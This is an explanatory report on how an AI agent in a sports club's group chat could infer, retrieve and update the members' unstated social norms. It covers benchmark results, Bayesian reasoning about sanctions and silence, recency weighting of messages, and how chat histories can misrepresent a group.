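LoSoNA tests this step separately from search by putting the whole chat in the prompt. Winiarek and colleagues gave language models group chats in which the members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no", or deflecting praise instead of accepting it. The model then writes one reply to a final message, and that reply can either follow the norm or break it. The chats average 27 messages. Two or three messages in each chat show the norm, and the rest are ordinary talk.

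The researchers discarded scenarios that a baseline model got right without seeing any precedents, so general good manners are rarely enough to pass the remaining 38. In June 2026 they tested eight models, sampling three replies per scenario and counting a pass if at least two followed the norm.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told that a local norm may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
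| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

The prompt in the second column includes a hint that the conversation may contain a repeated local pattern or norm, without naming the norm. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18 of the 24 scenarios it had failed and still passed the other 14. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 could evidently infer a norm from two or three examples, but usually didn't treat the examples as relevant without the hint. A vaguer instruction to fit the chat's tone and habits made no difference on average (32.2%). The hint is easy to add, but Mistral's score fell with it, so it is worth testing on the model in question.

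Winiarek and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to find earlier messages like the final one and imitate the responses to them. Scores were close to the maximum. The researchers left this prompt out of their main results because they wanted to test whether models would use this strategy without being told to. Developers don't need to test that, so they could include the instruction in any retrieval system.

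It would be a bad instruction for the club, though, because the club's agent would find the former treasurer's reminders and write a third. Imitation works in LoSoNA because the researchers wrote each chat so that the repeated pattern was the norm. LoSoNA also leaves out sanctions, the reactions that penalise a breach, so a high score shows that a model can pick up what members regularly do, but not whether it can tell a norm from a habit.

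The chats are synthetic and test one norm at a time, and with 38 scenarios the margins of error are wide (68% to 92% for Claude Fable 5 with the hint). A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 85 and was more lenient than the judge. Rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8 left the main pattern unchanged. The order of the top two models is therefore uncertain, but the hint clearly helped both a great deal.

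### Copying the rule and the quirks

Wynn and colleagues tested whether an agent could tell an enforced rule from other things that members happen to do. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, debates exam questions with two other AI agents, which answer "No response." whenever its message breaks their hidden rule. The 48 rules are arbitrary so that no model could know them from training. For example, one requires a star symbol, and another replaces "answer" with the invented word "prablix".

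Because memory alone had not been enough, even with Claude Sonnet, the researchers added what they call a normative module, in which a second model rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They built four versions:

- Direct Edit shows the second model transcripts of the established agents talking and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit the description.
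- Contrastive also writes a description, but bases it on the differences between messages from agents who follow the rule and newcomer messages that the group refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind records what the newcomer thinks the rule is and what each established agent seems to think it is, and revises both after every debate.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable, and its messages followed the rule 61% of the time on average. With Infer + Edit, the rate was 63% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Rules that needed a small insertion, such as a symbol, were much easier to follow (61%) than rules that required a word an exact number of times (17%). Some differences had little to do with a rule's difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but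 only 1.6% of the time when the word was "zorbax".

The researchers then gave individual agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one debate group, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only habits. Models that followed the real rule better generally copied more habits too. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use refusals, copied somewhat fewer, but a more accurate description of the rule did not reliably reduce the copying.

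Developmental psychologists call this over-imitation, and children do it too. But Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied this habit had little room left for the answer or the rule. Accuracy and rule-following both fell by over 50% for Gemma 4 31B, the best editor until then.

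These results may understate what a model could do in the club, because a model knows from training why people dislike having their debts announced, whereas nobody can work out "prablix" by reasoning. The refusals also gave no clue to what was wrong. But the confusion between a group's rule and one member's habit does apply to the club, because the same man sent both public reminders in its history. He may have been following the club's norm or just his own habit.

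### What a sanction adds

When everyone conforms, a norm and a mere habit can produce identical messages. The difference shows when someone deviates, because others may well object to a broken norm but won't object to a dropped habit. One breach and the reaction to it can therefore be more informative than dozens of conforming messages.

People reason this way too. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019), 200 Americans judged short illustrated stories. In one, a customer finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Participants then thought it less likely that the restaurant had a norm of returning trays. If another customer asked the first to take the tray back, they thought it more likely again. A story about littering produced the same pattern. Tan and Ong's models, which update the probability of a norm using Bayes'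 rule, predicted participants' judgments closely, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98.

The same reasoning applies to the former treasurer's first reminder. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the club has a norm against naming late payers. A late payment draws a public reminder 30% of the time without the norm and 5% of the time with it. Seeing a reminder therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or one sixth, which lowers its probability from 50% to 14%.

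If a public reminder draws an objection 40% of the time when there is a norm and 5% when there isn't, the "ouch" reply multiplies the odds of a norm by 8 and raises its probability from 14% to 57%. If nobody had objected, the probability would have fallen only to 10%, because most breaches go unchallenged even where there is a norm. An agent that retrieves the reminder without the reply would therefore be fairly confident, but wrong, that there is no norm.

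These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often members say "ouch" when they don't mean it. In a club where friends tease each other and 20% of harmless reminders get an "ouch", the probability would reach only 25%.

### Why similarity search misses sanctions

To use a sanction as evidence, the agent has to retrieve it together with the breach. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), a companion benchmark to LoSoNA, distinguishes six forms that sanctions take in group chats. The examples below apply these forms to the reminder "Tom, Priya, subs please!"

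| Sanction | Example in the club | Likely result of a search for fee reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rebuke | "Please don't name people in here" | May appear, though it doesn't mention fees |
| Oblique remark | "Good to know where we all stand" | Probably missed |
| Disapproving emoji | Two eye-rolls | Missed, because there is no text to match |
| Change of subject | "Anyway, who's driving on Saturday?" | Missed |
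| Silence | No reply or reaction | Missed, because there is nothing to find |
| Mocking echo | "TOM, PRIYA, SUBS PLEEEASE" | Found, but easy to mistake for another reminder |

The search is most likely to find the message that mockingly repeats an earlier one, which is also the easiest to misread. An agent that took it literally would count the sender's disapproval as another precedent for naming people.

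Attaching each precedent's emoji, replies and next few messages recovers most of these reactions, but silence is harder to interpret. Koudenburg's *How do you express your disapproval without using words?* describes research showing that a speaker can interpret even a brief pause after stating an opinion as disagreement. In a chat, an hour without a reply may only mean that people are at work, so the agent would have to compare the reminder with similar messages. If nine out of ten of the treasurer's other announcements drew a reply or a reaction by the next day and his reminders drew none, the silence was probably a reaction to the reminders, but not if members ignored most of his messages.

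Models also have trouble interpreting sanctions they can see. In SCENE, the tested model joins a live chat with three or four AI characters who follow a hidden norm and react when the model breaks it. Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often the model then backed down within three turns, for example by apologising or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of sanctions and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 57.6%. Across all six models tested, the rate was 80.4% for direct rebukes and 61.4% for mockery. The difference between rebukes and mockery is approximate, because the characters' reactions matched the intended type in only about 72% of cases.

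An agent can apologise and back down without knowing what it did wrong. In *It's easier than causing confrontation*, Rashidi, Kapadia and colleagues (2020) studied how social media users sanction one another and found that sanctions do not always help people understand what they did wrong either.

An agent that reads a chat history has less evidence about a norm than one in a live chat, because the sanctions it sees are for other people's messages. *SCENE* includes some evidence on learning by watching. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a norm in a smaller share of their later actions when the characters had demonstrated it more often before the model's first violation. The correlations were modest (−0.33 and −0.24), and the other four models showed no clear relationship. Default habits also interfered with compliance. Models complied 99% of the time when the norm was to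 address people informally, but only 64% of the time when it was to address them formally, even though everyone else in the chat did so.

### Counting missing messages

A norm that everybody follows produces no breaches and therefore no sanctions, but the agent can still learn from what members don't do. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes an algorithm that observes other agents without seeing rewards or sanctions. It could identify what was prohibited and required when all the agents complied fully.

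In the club, ten payments have been late since the new treasurer took over, and nobody has posted a public reminder. With the same rates as before, the chance that a late payment draws no reminder is 0.70 without a norm and 0.95 with one. If the occasions are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by

(0.95 ÷ 0.70)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 21

If the odds started even, the norm is now about 95% likely. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses the same kind of update for simulated agents. For each candidate norm, an agent compares how likely everyone's actions would be with and without that norm in force. The agents assume that everyone else already knows the norms, which keeps the calculation manageable but isn't a safe assumption in a club with new members.

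The result depends on the number of occasions and on how often members would post reminders if they felt free to:

| Late payments, none followed by a public reminder | Probability of a norm if 30% would otherwise draw one | Probability of a norm if 10% would otherwise draw one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 71% | 54% |
| 10 | 95% | 63% |

If no payments were late, 14 months without a reminder would not be evidence of a norm. The agent therefore needs to know how many payments were late, and a retriever cannot supply that number because it returns only messages that exist. The club's bank records contain it. They could also help with the 30% figure. If seven payments were late in the former treasurer's time, his two reminders would suggest a rate of about 29%, though seven cases give only a rough estimate. Most norms have no comparable record, since nobody lists, for example, the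 occasions on which someone could have mentioned a member's divorce and didn't.

The agent would also have to check every message since the change of treasurer to be sure that none was a reminder. If it overlooked a single reminder, the true probability would be 72% instead of 95%.

Even a correct count can't distinguish a norm from a habit. The new treasurer may simply prefer private messages, and perhaps nobody would mind if someone else posted a reminder. Suppose the agent starts by considering three explanations equally likely: a norm against public reminders, her personal habit, or neither, meaning the club still names late payers as it used to. If a public reminder is just as rare under her habit as under a norm, ten late payments without one leave the norm at 49%, the habit at 49% and neither at 2%. The missing reminders almost rule out the third explanation, but they don't show that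 anyone would object to a reminder. The agent needs a sanction, a clear statement from a member, or an answer to a direct question to establish that.

### Examples or stated norms

Developers also have to choose what to store. The agent could retrieve past messages and infer the norm each time, or it could infer norms in advance, store them as sentences such as "Contact late payers privately", and retrieve those.

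*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on retrieving stated norms, though for national cultures, not chat groups. Its question sets include requests for advice in which a local custom matters. For example, someone who asks about sunscreen for a trip may also need to know what clothing people there expect. The researchers measured how many answers contained at least one claim that matched the relevant norm. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote all the answers. It received the three best matches from a store of 2,016 stated norms in one condition, and three worked examples of good answers in another, the same three for every question in a set.

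| What the model received | SafeWorld (483 questions) | CultureBank (1,885 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 52.4% | 81.3% |
| Three stated norms, found by word matching | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| Three stated norms, found by embeddings | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Three fixed worked examples | 58.6% | 77.8% |
| Norms written for the question by a specially trained model | 76.8% | 81.6% |

Retrieving stated norms made the answers worse on both sets, and much worse on CultureBank. This is probably because the store often lacked the norm needed to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues filled it from their training data to check whether access to that data alone would explain their system's results, so it was not a complete reference. The retriever returned its three best matches even when none applied, and the model may have used them anyway.

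They also had an untrained 9-billion-parameter model write norms for each question before the smaller model answered. This alone raised the SafeWorld score from 52.4% to 72.7%, although some of the gain may come from using a larger model. Giving the larger model retrieved norms lowered the score to 66.3% with word matching and 68.3% with embeddings. On CultureBank, retrieved norms helped slightly, raising the score from 67.7% to between 69% and 70%. Giving the larger model three examples of how to get from a situation to a norm helped more, raising the scores to 74.1% on SafeWorld and 74.9% on CultureBank. When people scored a sample of 50 SafeWorld questions, there was no clear difference between the version with examples (75%) and the specially trained model (73%).

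The examples in this experiment were fixed. They showed the model how to do the task but didn't supply the norm for each question, so the experiment didn't directly compare retrieving examples with retrieving norms. It does show that a store of stated norms can do harm when it has gaps, and a small group's store would have many. If the club's agent had to decide whether to announce that Priya was injured, the closest stored norm might be the one about contacting late payers privately. The agent would then have to judge whether the club's discretion about money extends to health.

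The original messages can help with that judgment because they preserve details that a summary drops, such as who was speaking and what members objected to. Writing down a rule can also introduce errors. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, Infer + Edit and Direct Edit both worked from examples of members following the rule, but Infer + Edit, which had to describe the rule first, did far worse with weaker models. An agent that has stored a false rule may apply it every time the subject comes up.

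Stated norms still have the advantage that members can read and correct them, which matters if the group is to approve the agent's rules. They are also short and can include conditions such as "only the treasurer". A developer could link each stored norm to the messages behind it, as SpeakerMem-R1 does, and add a note of other possible explanations. For the club, the entry might be "Contact late payers privately", with links to the new treasurer's request and the "ouch". It could also include the count of ten late payments without a public reminder and a note that private contact may be only the new treasurer's preference.

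## When the history is out of date

Even if an agent infers a norm correctly from past messages, the group may have changed it since. Winiarek and colleagues point out that local norms evolve as groups change, and Wynn and colleagues cite research in which norms emerged and shifted within a single episode of interaction. The sports club's agent therefore has to judge whether each precedent still applies.

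### Four ways a precedent expires

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes norm changes that nobody directs from those that somebody makes on purpose. An agent reading a chat can usefully separate four cases, because they leave different evidence.

| How the precedent expired | Example in the club | Evidence in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Open reversal | A member writes "no more naming people, please" and the others agree | A message rejecting the old practice |
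| Drift | Members used to tease anyone who missed a penalty, and gradually stopped | Fewer jokes |
| Change of members or roles | The treasurer who posted the reminders leaves | Perhaps a farewell message, which doesn't mention reminders |
| Passing situation | The pitch deposit is due on Friday, so everyone accepts daily public chasing that week | The deadline, if anyone mentioned it |

Temporary situations can last for months. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that changes in the law during the COVID-19 pandemic sometimes led to new informal norms about distancing. A club chat from 2020 might contain sharp objections to sharing lifts, but these don't show how members feel about it now. Prohibitions expire as well as permissions, and an agent that relies on an old prohibition will stay silent when it could have helped.

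### Why search keeps returning old precedents

None of these four changes affects a message's similarity score. If the club banned public reminders tomorrow, the former treasurer's reminders would still match a search for fee reminders just as well.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem with 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The test stored every version of each fact as a separate statement, and its questions asked for the current one. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and word matching did for 59%.

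Lewis and colleagues could update their system's facts by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, because editors had already rewritten the articles, but nobody publishes a dated new edition of a club's norms. Deleting every message more than a year old would remove the two reminders, but it would also remove the only evidence of norms that still hold but haven't come up since. A system that keeps every message can be slow to adapt, as PaperPing was when groups' interests changed.

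### Recognising a change and acting on it

The new treasurer asked for privacy but didn't say that public reminders were over, so the agent has to infer it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants can make such inferences about a single user. In each of 400 scenarios, a report of a later event implicitly invalidates something the user said earlier, and both statements appear in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

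In half the scenarios, the two statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, the second statement describes a change that affects the first, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers asked three kinds of question. The scores below average the two halves.

| Test | Example for the injured cyclist | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMem |
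|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the change | Does the user still commute by cycling? | 80.5% | 22.0% | 37.0% | 90.0% |
| Rejecting a false premise | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 76.5% |
| Acting on the change | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 63.0% | 23.0% | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| Overall | | 55.2% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 68.0% |

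Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the models that received the history directly. The benchmark's code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, also lists a score of 28.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The memory systems LightMem and CUPMem both ran on the older GPT-4o-mini. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built themselves, checks older entries whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold.

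The false-premise test is the most relevant to an unprompted reminder. Gemini usually recognised outdated information when asked about it directly, but usually went along with it when a question was worded as if it were still true. An agent that starts from a draft naming late payers has already assumed that the club accepts such messages.

LightMem's failures show that retrieving the new statement is often not enough. On the direct questions, its top 20 results included the new statement 77.5% of the time, but the old statement ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new one in 5.2%. Even when LightMem retrieved the new statement, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 78.6% of the requests that depended on the change.

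In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the old statement. They gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. With the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the obsolete one.

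A longer reply can also depend on an old assumption without stating it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, give the example of weekend suggestions that still suit Seattle after the user has moved to Austin. They had GPT-5.5 check drafts for outdated assumptions, starting from what each draft said. It found 88% of them in answers to direct questions, but only 38% in answers to open-ended requests.

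Their system, StateAuditor, also lists what has changed and checks the draft against each change. On STALE, replies drafted by Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% before this audit and 73.6% after it. The club's agent could use the same kind of check. "Tom, Priya, subs please!" doesn't mention what the club accepts, so an auditor that started from the draft's words might find nothing to correct.

These studies concern facts and personal preferences, so applying them to group norms is an inference. The inference is safe for search, since a retriever scores messages about norms the same way as any others. It is less certain for the later steps, because each test question has one correct current answer, while a group may spend months with half its members still following the old norm. On the other hand, many of Poikarayil and colleagues' obsolete facts were true in the real world and the "current"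 ones were invented, so the models' training favoured the wrong answer, whereas in the club ordinary good manners favour the newer practice.

### Weighting messages by age

The simplest remedy is to reduce a message's score as it gets older:

weighted score = similarity × 2<sup>−age ÷ half-life</sup>

The half-life is the time a message takes to lose half its weight. Suppose the developer sets it to six months and the agent searches with its draft reminder. The former treasurer's message has a similarity of 0.9 and is 14 months old, so its score falls to 0.9 × 2<sup>−14/6</sup>, or about 0.18. The new treasurer's request has a similarity of 0.5 but is one month old, so its score falls only to about 0.45 and it now ranks first.

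The same weight can hide the only precedent for a yearly event. Suppose that last year someone posted the winners of the club's awards before the dinner, and several members complained. This year the agent is considering a post about the winners. The complaints are 12 months old, so even with a similarity of 0.9 they score 0.23. Yesterday someone asked what time the dinner starts. That message has a similarity of 0.3, but it is so recent that its score stays close to 0.3, and it ranks higher. If a few more recent messages about the dinner also outrank the complaints, the complaints drop out of the results.

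A 12-month half-life would handle both examples. The request would outscore the reminder by 0.47 to 0.40, and the complaints would score 0.45. But a developer could choose that half-life only by knowing which precedents still held, and in that case the agent wouldn't need the weighting.

The form of the formula matters too. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds a bonus for recency instead of multiplying:

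score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5<sup>age ÷ half-life</sup>

With Grofsky's default half-life of 14 days, the old reminder scores 0.63 and the new request 0.42, so the reminder still ranks higher. Every message keeps at least 70% of its similarity score regardless of age, which protects expired precedents as well as yearly ones. In Grofsky's tests on descriptions of software vulnerabilities, the recency bonus raised the rate at which the newest relevant item reached the top ten from 0% to 60%. On a large set of login records, the rate was 0% with the default settings and 100% after tuning, but a club has no labelled data to tune on.

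Age may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) contrasts a genetic test result, which stays true for life, with a blood pressure reading, which may be out of date the next day. Applying one decay rate to everything did 18 times worse than ignoring time. In Wikipedia articles and simulated patient records, facts that had lasted a long time were generally less likely to be replaced. If norms behave similarly, a custom that a club has kept for ten years is a safer guide than one from last month, but a recency weight would favor the newer one.

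Karhade's method resets a value's age when a later observation confirms it. A developer could do the same by measuring each norm's age from the last time members followed it without objection. This would keep active traditions from being treated as out of date, but it wouldn't help with norms that members follow by staying silent.

Norms may also change suddenly rather than fade. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes social change as often happening in jumps, and cites experiments in which a whole group could adopt a minority's convention once the minority was large enough. A decay curve gives too little weight to old but still valid precedents before such a jump, and too much to recent but outdated ones just after it.

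Some memory systems use a different decay rate for each type of information. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), half-lives range from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity and relationships, so a 14-month-old message of any type would have practically no weight. The system in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) never lets core facts about a user decay, which the paper calls "a policy decision rather than a measurement". Each retrieval also slows a memory's decay, so a memory retrieved ten times fades at about 22% of the normal rate. This would be a problem in the club, because every late payment would lead the agent to retrieve the old reminders, which would then decay more slowly even though no member had endorsed them.

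### Showing dates and linking replacements

A developer can leave old messages in the results and show the model when each was posted. In Murshed's experiments, this worked better than reordering the results. Without dates, moving the newest of the top matches to the front put the current fact first 92.5% of the time, but the share of questions a model answered correctly from the results fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The results still included older versions that misled the model. When each statement included its year, accuracy rose to 95.7%.

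Dates take almost no effort to add, so every system should include them. They aren't always enough, though. Poikarayil and colleagues' models had the order of the statements and still made mistakes. Dates also help only if the search finds the newer message, and a newer message doesn't always replace an older one. If a new member named a late payer yesterday, that would be the club's most recent precedent, but it wouldn't overrule the treasurer.

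A supersession link records that one item has replaced another. In the club's index, one could connect the new treasurer's request to the two reminders. Whenever the search found a reminder, the program could then add the request and label the reminder as replaced. This prevents the program from retrieving only the old message, provided that it uses the links. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. As installed, Graphiti ranked a current fact first for 34.7% of questions. That rose to 83.3% when Murshed put the valid facts first.

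Linking two messages is safer than deleting one, because a developer can remove a wrong link and still have both messages. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published system that edits or deletes old entries when new ones arrive. When a small model made the decisions, the system deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 13.3% of the facts, no version remained in the search results.

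The difficult part is recognising that two messages concern the same norm. When Murshed's later statements used short forms of names, the score of a method that matched statements by similarity and overwrote the old ones fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Messages such as "Tom, Priya, subs please!" and "message me privately about money" may be even harder to match, because they don't share even a name.

Models can miss even explicit reversals, which should be the easiest changes to link to the earlier decisions they reverse. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. GPT-5 named all the overruled cases correctly for 71% of the decisions, though newer models may well do better. The median decision was over 17,000 words long. Chat messages are far shorter, but people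 may write "let's not do that again" without saying what "that" is.

### Detecting drift and changes of role

Drift happens without a message that an agent could link to, so the agent has to notice that something has become less common. Grofsky tested a simple detector that grouped records by topic each week and labelled each topic as growing, shrinking or shifting. It scored 0.08 out of 1 when it compared each week with the previous one, and 0.49 when it used a longer-term baseline.

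In a small chat, the main problem is the lack of data. If members used to post two jokes a month about missed penalties, and the jokes came at random, a month without one would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Three months in a row without one would happen only 0.2% of the time, so the agent could reasonably suspect a change, unless nobody was playing because it was summer. But if the former treasurer posted two reminders a year, six months without one would happen by chance 37% of the time. Change detection can therefore work for frequent habits, but rarely for the occasional, sensitive messages where a mistake matters most.

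Role changes are easier to detect because a developer can record who held which role and when. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to help an AI agent rejoin a team after an absence. Each stored item includes its period of validity, the roles it applies to, and links to whatever it depends on or has been replaced by. The system checks all of these against the team's current state before the agent can use the item.

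On a version of STALE's harder half, TRACE beat the best of the simpler methods by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no consistent advantage on a benchmark where updates were explicit. On a subset of STALE, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens.

For the club, a developer could attach the two reminders to the former treasurer's term of office and flag them when he left. Flagging them is better than having them expire automatically, because members might expect any treasurer to post reminders, in which case the norm still holds. Precedents from a temporary situation could also have an end date, but only if somebody wrote something like "just until Friday".

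### Asking when the evidence is old

If the only evidence is old, or a flag leaves its status in doubt, the agent can ask, but this easily becomes a nuisance. In Sun and He's tests, StateAuditor sometimes added a question to confirm that its information was still current. Language models that judged 162 such replies rated 56% to 94% of the questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. A version that corrected outdated assumptions but never asked scored 72.3% on STALE, slightly below the full system's 73.6%. It rewrote 3% of replies that had no conflict, while the full system rewrote 80%.

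Asking "May I name the people who haven't paid?" in the club's chat would itself embarrass them, so the agent should ask the new treasurer privately. Her reply would be a dated statement from the current treasurer, and a developer could link it to the old reminders as their replacement. It would still be only her view of what the members accept, and the agent would need to ask again when someone else takes over.

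## When the history does not represent the group

Even an up-to-date history contains only part of what members think. Suppose Priya objects to public reminders. Her objection reaches the agent's model only if she writes it in this chat, nobody deletes it, the index keeps it, and a search ranks it in the top *k*.

These losses would do little harm if approval and disapproval were lost equally often. But suppose 80% of approving reactions get through each of the six steps and only 50% of objections do. The ratio of approval to objection then grows by a factor of 1.6 at each step, or about 17 (1.6<sup>6</sup>) over all six, so an evenly divided club would appear to be 94% in favour.

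### Who belongs and who writes

A chat's history includes messages from people who have left and few from people who have just joined. The club's former treasurer wrote both public reminders, so the person who most influences the agent's reminder may never read it. People who leave because they dislike how a group behaves also stop adding objections, so the later history comes from people who tolerated that behavior.

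Among the people who stay, a few usually write most of the messages. When a computing conference moved online in 2020, 21% of the members of its main Slack channel (252 of 1,223) posted there (Donaldson, 2020, *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference*). Conference attendees are mostly strangers who meet for a week, so private chats are a better comparison for the club. *Share and Multiply* (Seufert, Poignée and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,956 WhatsApp chats containing nearly 77 million messages. In groups of 11 to 30 people, the three busiest members sent 49% of the messages on average. If the club's four busiest members are equally active, its top three send 56%, only a little above that average.

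The true imbalance in the WhatsApp groups was probably greater, because the exported chats omit anyone who never posted, joined or left during the period they cover. People also chose which chats to submit, so the sample may not be typical. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports that commenting on Reddit becomes more unequal as communities grow, though the increase slows in the very largest ones.

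This matters more if talkative and quiet members want different things, and Kim and Noh (2025) give a reason to suspect they do in *Disproportionate Voices*. They studied 260 million comments on Naver News, a South Korean news site, where the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments and the least active half wrote 15%. A classifier rated the frequent commenters' posts as hostile significantly more often. Participation was most unequal on political news, and the inequality rose sharply during presidential elections. The study suggests that frequent writers can differ in temperament from everyone else, and that the record may be least representative on the subjects people feel most strongly about. However, strangers arguing about politics are a poor model of a sports club, and the club's four talkative members may not be hostile at all.

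*Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) cites earlier research in which one of people's main reasons for not posting was that they needed to learn the group's norms first. A new club member who stays quiet for this reason adds nothing to the chat history, and an agent could easily mistake her silence for agreement.

### What people say elsewhere and what disappears

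Much of a group's conversation happens where the agent can't see it. The conference's Slack workspace carried 32,618 messages, only 4,928 (15%) of them in public channels. An agent limited to those channels would have missed the other 85%, though some of that was organisers' business, since Donaldson and the captain of the student volunteers each posted over 1,000 messages. In the club, the missing share is probably highest for conversations about money, because the new treasurer deals with it privately and members can complain to each other in the changing room.

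Deleted messages are also missing from the history. *Discord Unveiled* (2025) explains that someone who joins a server on Discord, a chat platform, can read only the messages that nobody has deleted, and the same applies to a program that collects the history. Some servers also delete old messages periodically, which removes approval and disapproval alike. Moderators delete more selectively. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that a significant fraction of Twitter users wrote at least some toxic posts, so removing them affects more than a fringe and changes the mix of the whole discussion.

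In a small chat, the effect of a deletion depends on which message is deleted. In the earlier calculation for the club, the former treasurer's first reminder and the "ouch" in reply gave a 57% probability of a norm against naming late payers. If the member who replied "ouch" deleted it to keep the peace, the agent would find a reminder that apparently drew no objection, and the probability would fall to 10%. If an administrator deleted the reminder instead, the agent would find an "ouch" with no indication of what prompted it.

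The index can lose evidence that is still in the chat. In Owolabi's synthetic groups, 89% of the facts planted in the conversations came out through behaviour, complaints or deflection, so an index that stored only explicit statements would miss most of them. Graphiti also scored zero on questions about members who had left, because newer material had overwritten what it knew about them. Retrieving the original messages scored 0.34. (There were only ten such questions.)

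### Five messages from a club of 20

Suppose instead that the agent drew five messages at random from a complete history. Four members write 75% of the messages, so the chance that all five come from them is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 24%. If the other 16 members are equally quiet, each writes about 1.6% of the messages. The chance that none of the five comes from a particular one of them, such as Priya, is then 0.984<sup>5</sup>, or 92%.

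| Messages drawn | Chance that none is from the 16 quieter members | Chance of missing a given quieter member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 50 | Practically 0% | 46% |
| 190 | Practically 0% | 5% |

A modest increase in *k* therefore ensures that the agent retrieves at least one message from the quieter members as a group, but the agent would need about 190 random messages to be 95% sure of including one from Priya. The second column is of little use if she is the person the reminder would hurt.

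Similarity search can return a more skewed sample than a random draw from the chat. Officers write most messages about money, so a search for fees draws on fewer authors than the chat as a whole. If the four active members wrote 90% of the messages about fees, five of those messages picked at random would all be theirs 59% of the time. Similarity ranking can skew the results further because people tend to repeat their own phrasing, so a query that closely matches one of the former treasurer's reminders will probably match the other too. A quiet member's contribution may be an emoji or a single word, which gives the search little to match.

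Search can also correct the imbalance. If Priya's only message in three years says that public reminders upset her, a search for objections could rank it first, but only if the agent runs that search.

### When a complete record misleads

An agent that could read everything members had written or said to each other might still be wrong about what they want. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a practice but go along with it because they believe the others accept it. The others then take their compliance as acceptance.

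Prentice and Miller (1993) documented this in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. Princeton undergraduates were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be. Their reports of their own comfort and their beliefs about the average student can't both be accurate, since the average student's comfort is the average of the students' own. Prentice and Miller also followed students over time and found that men's attitudes shifted towards the norm they had imagined, while women's did not. A mistaken belief about a group can become more accurate because people adjust to it.

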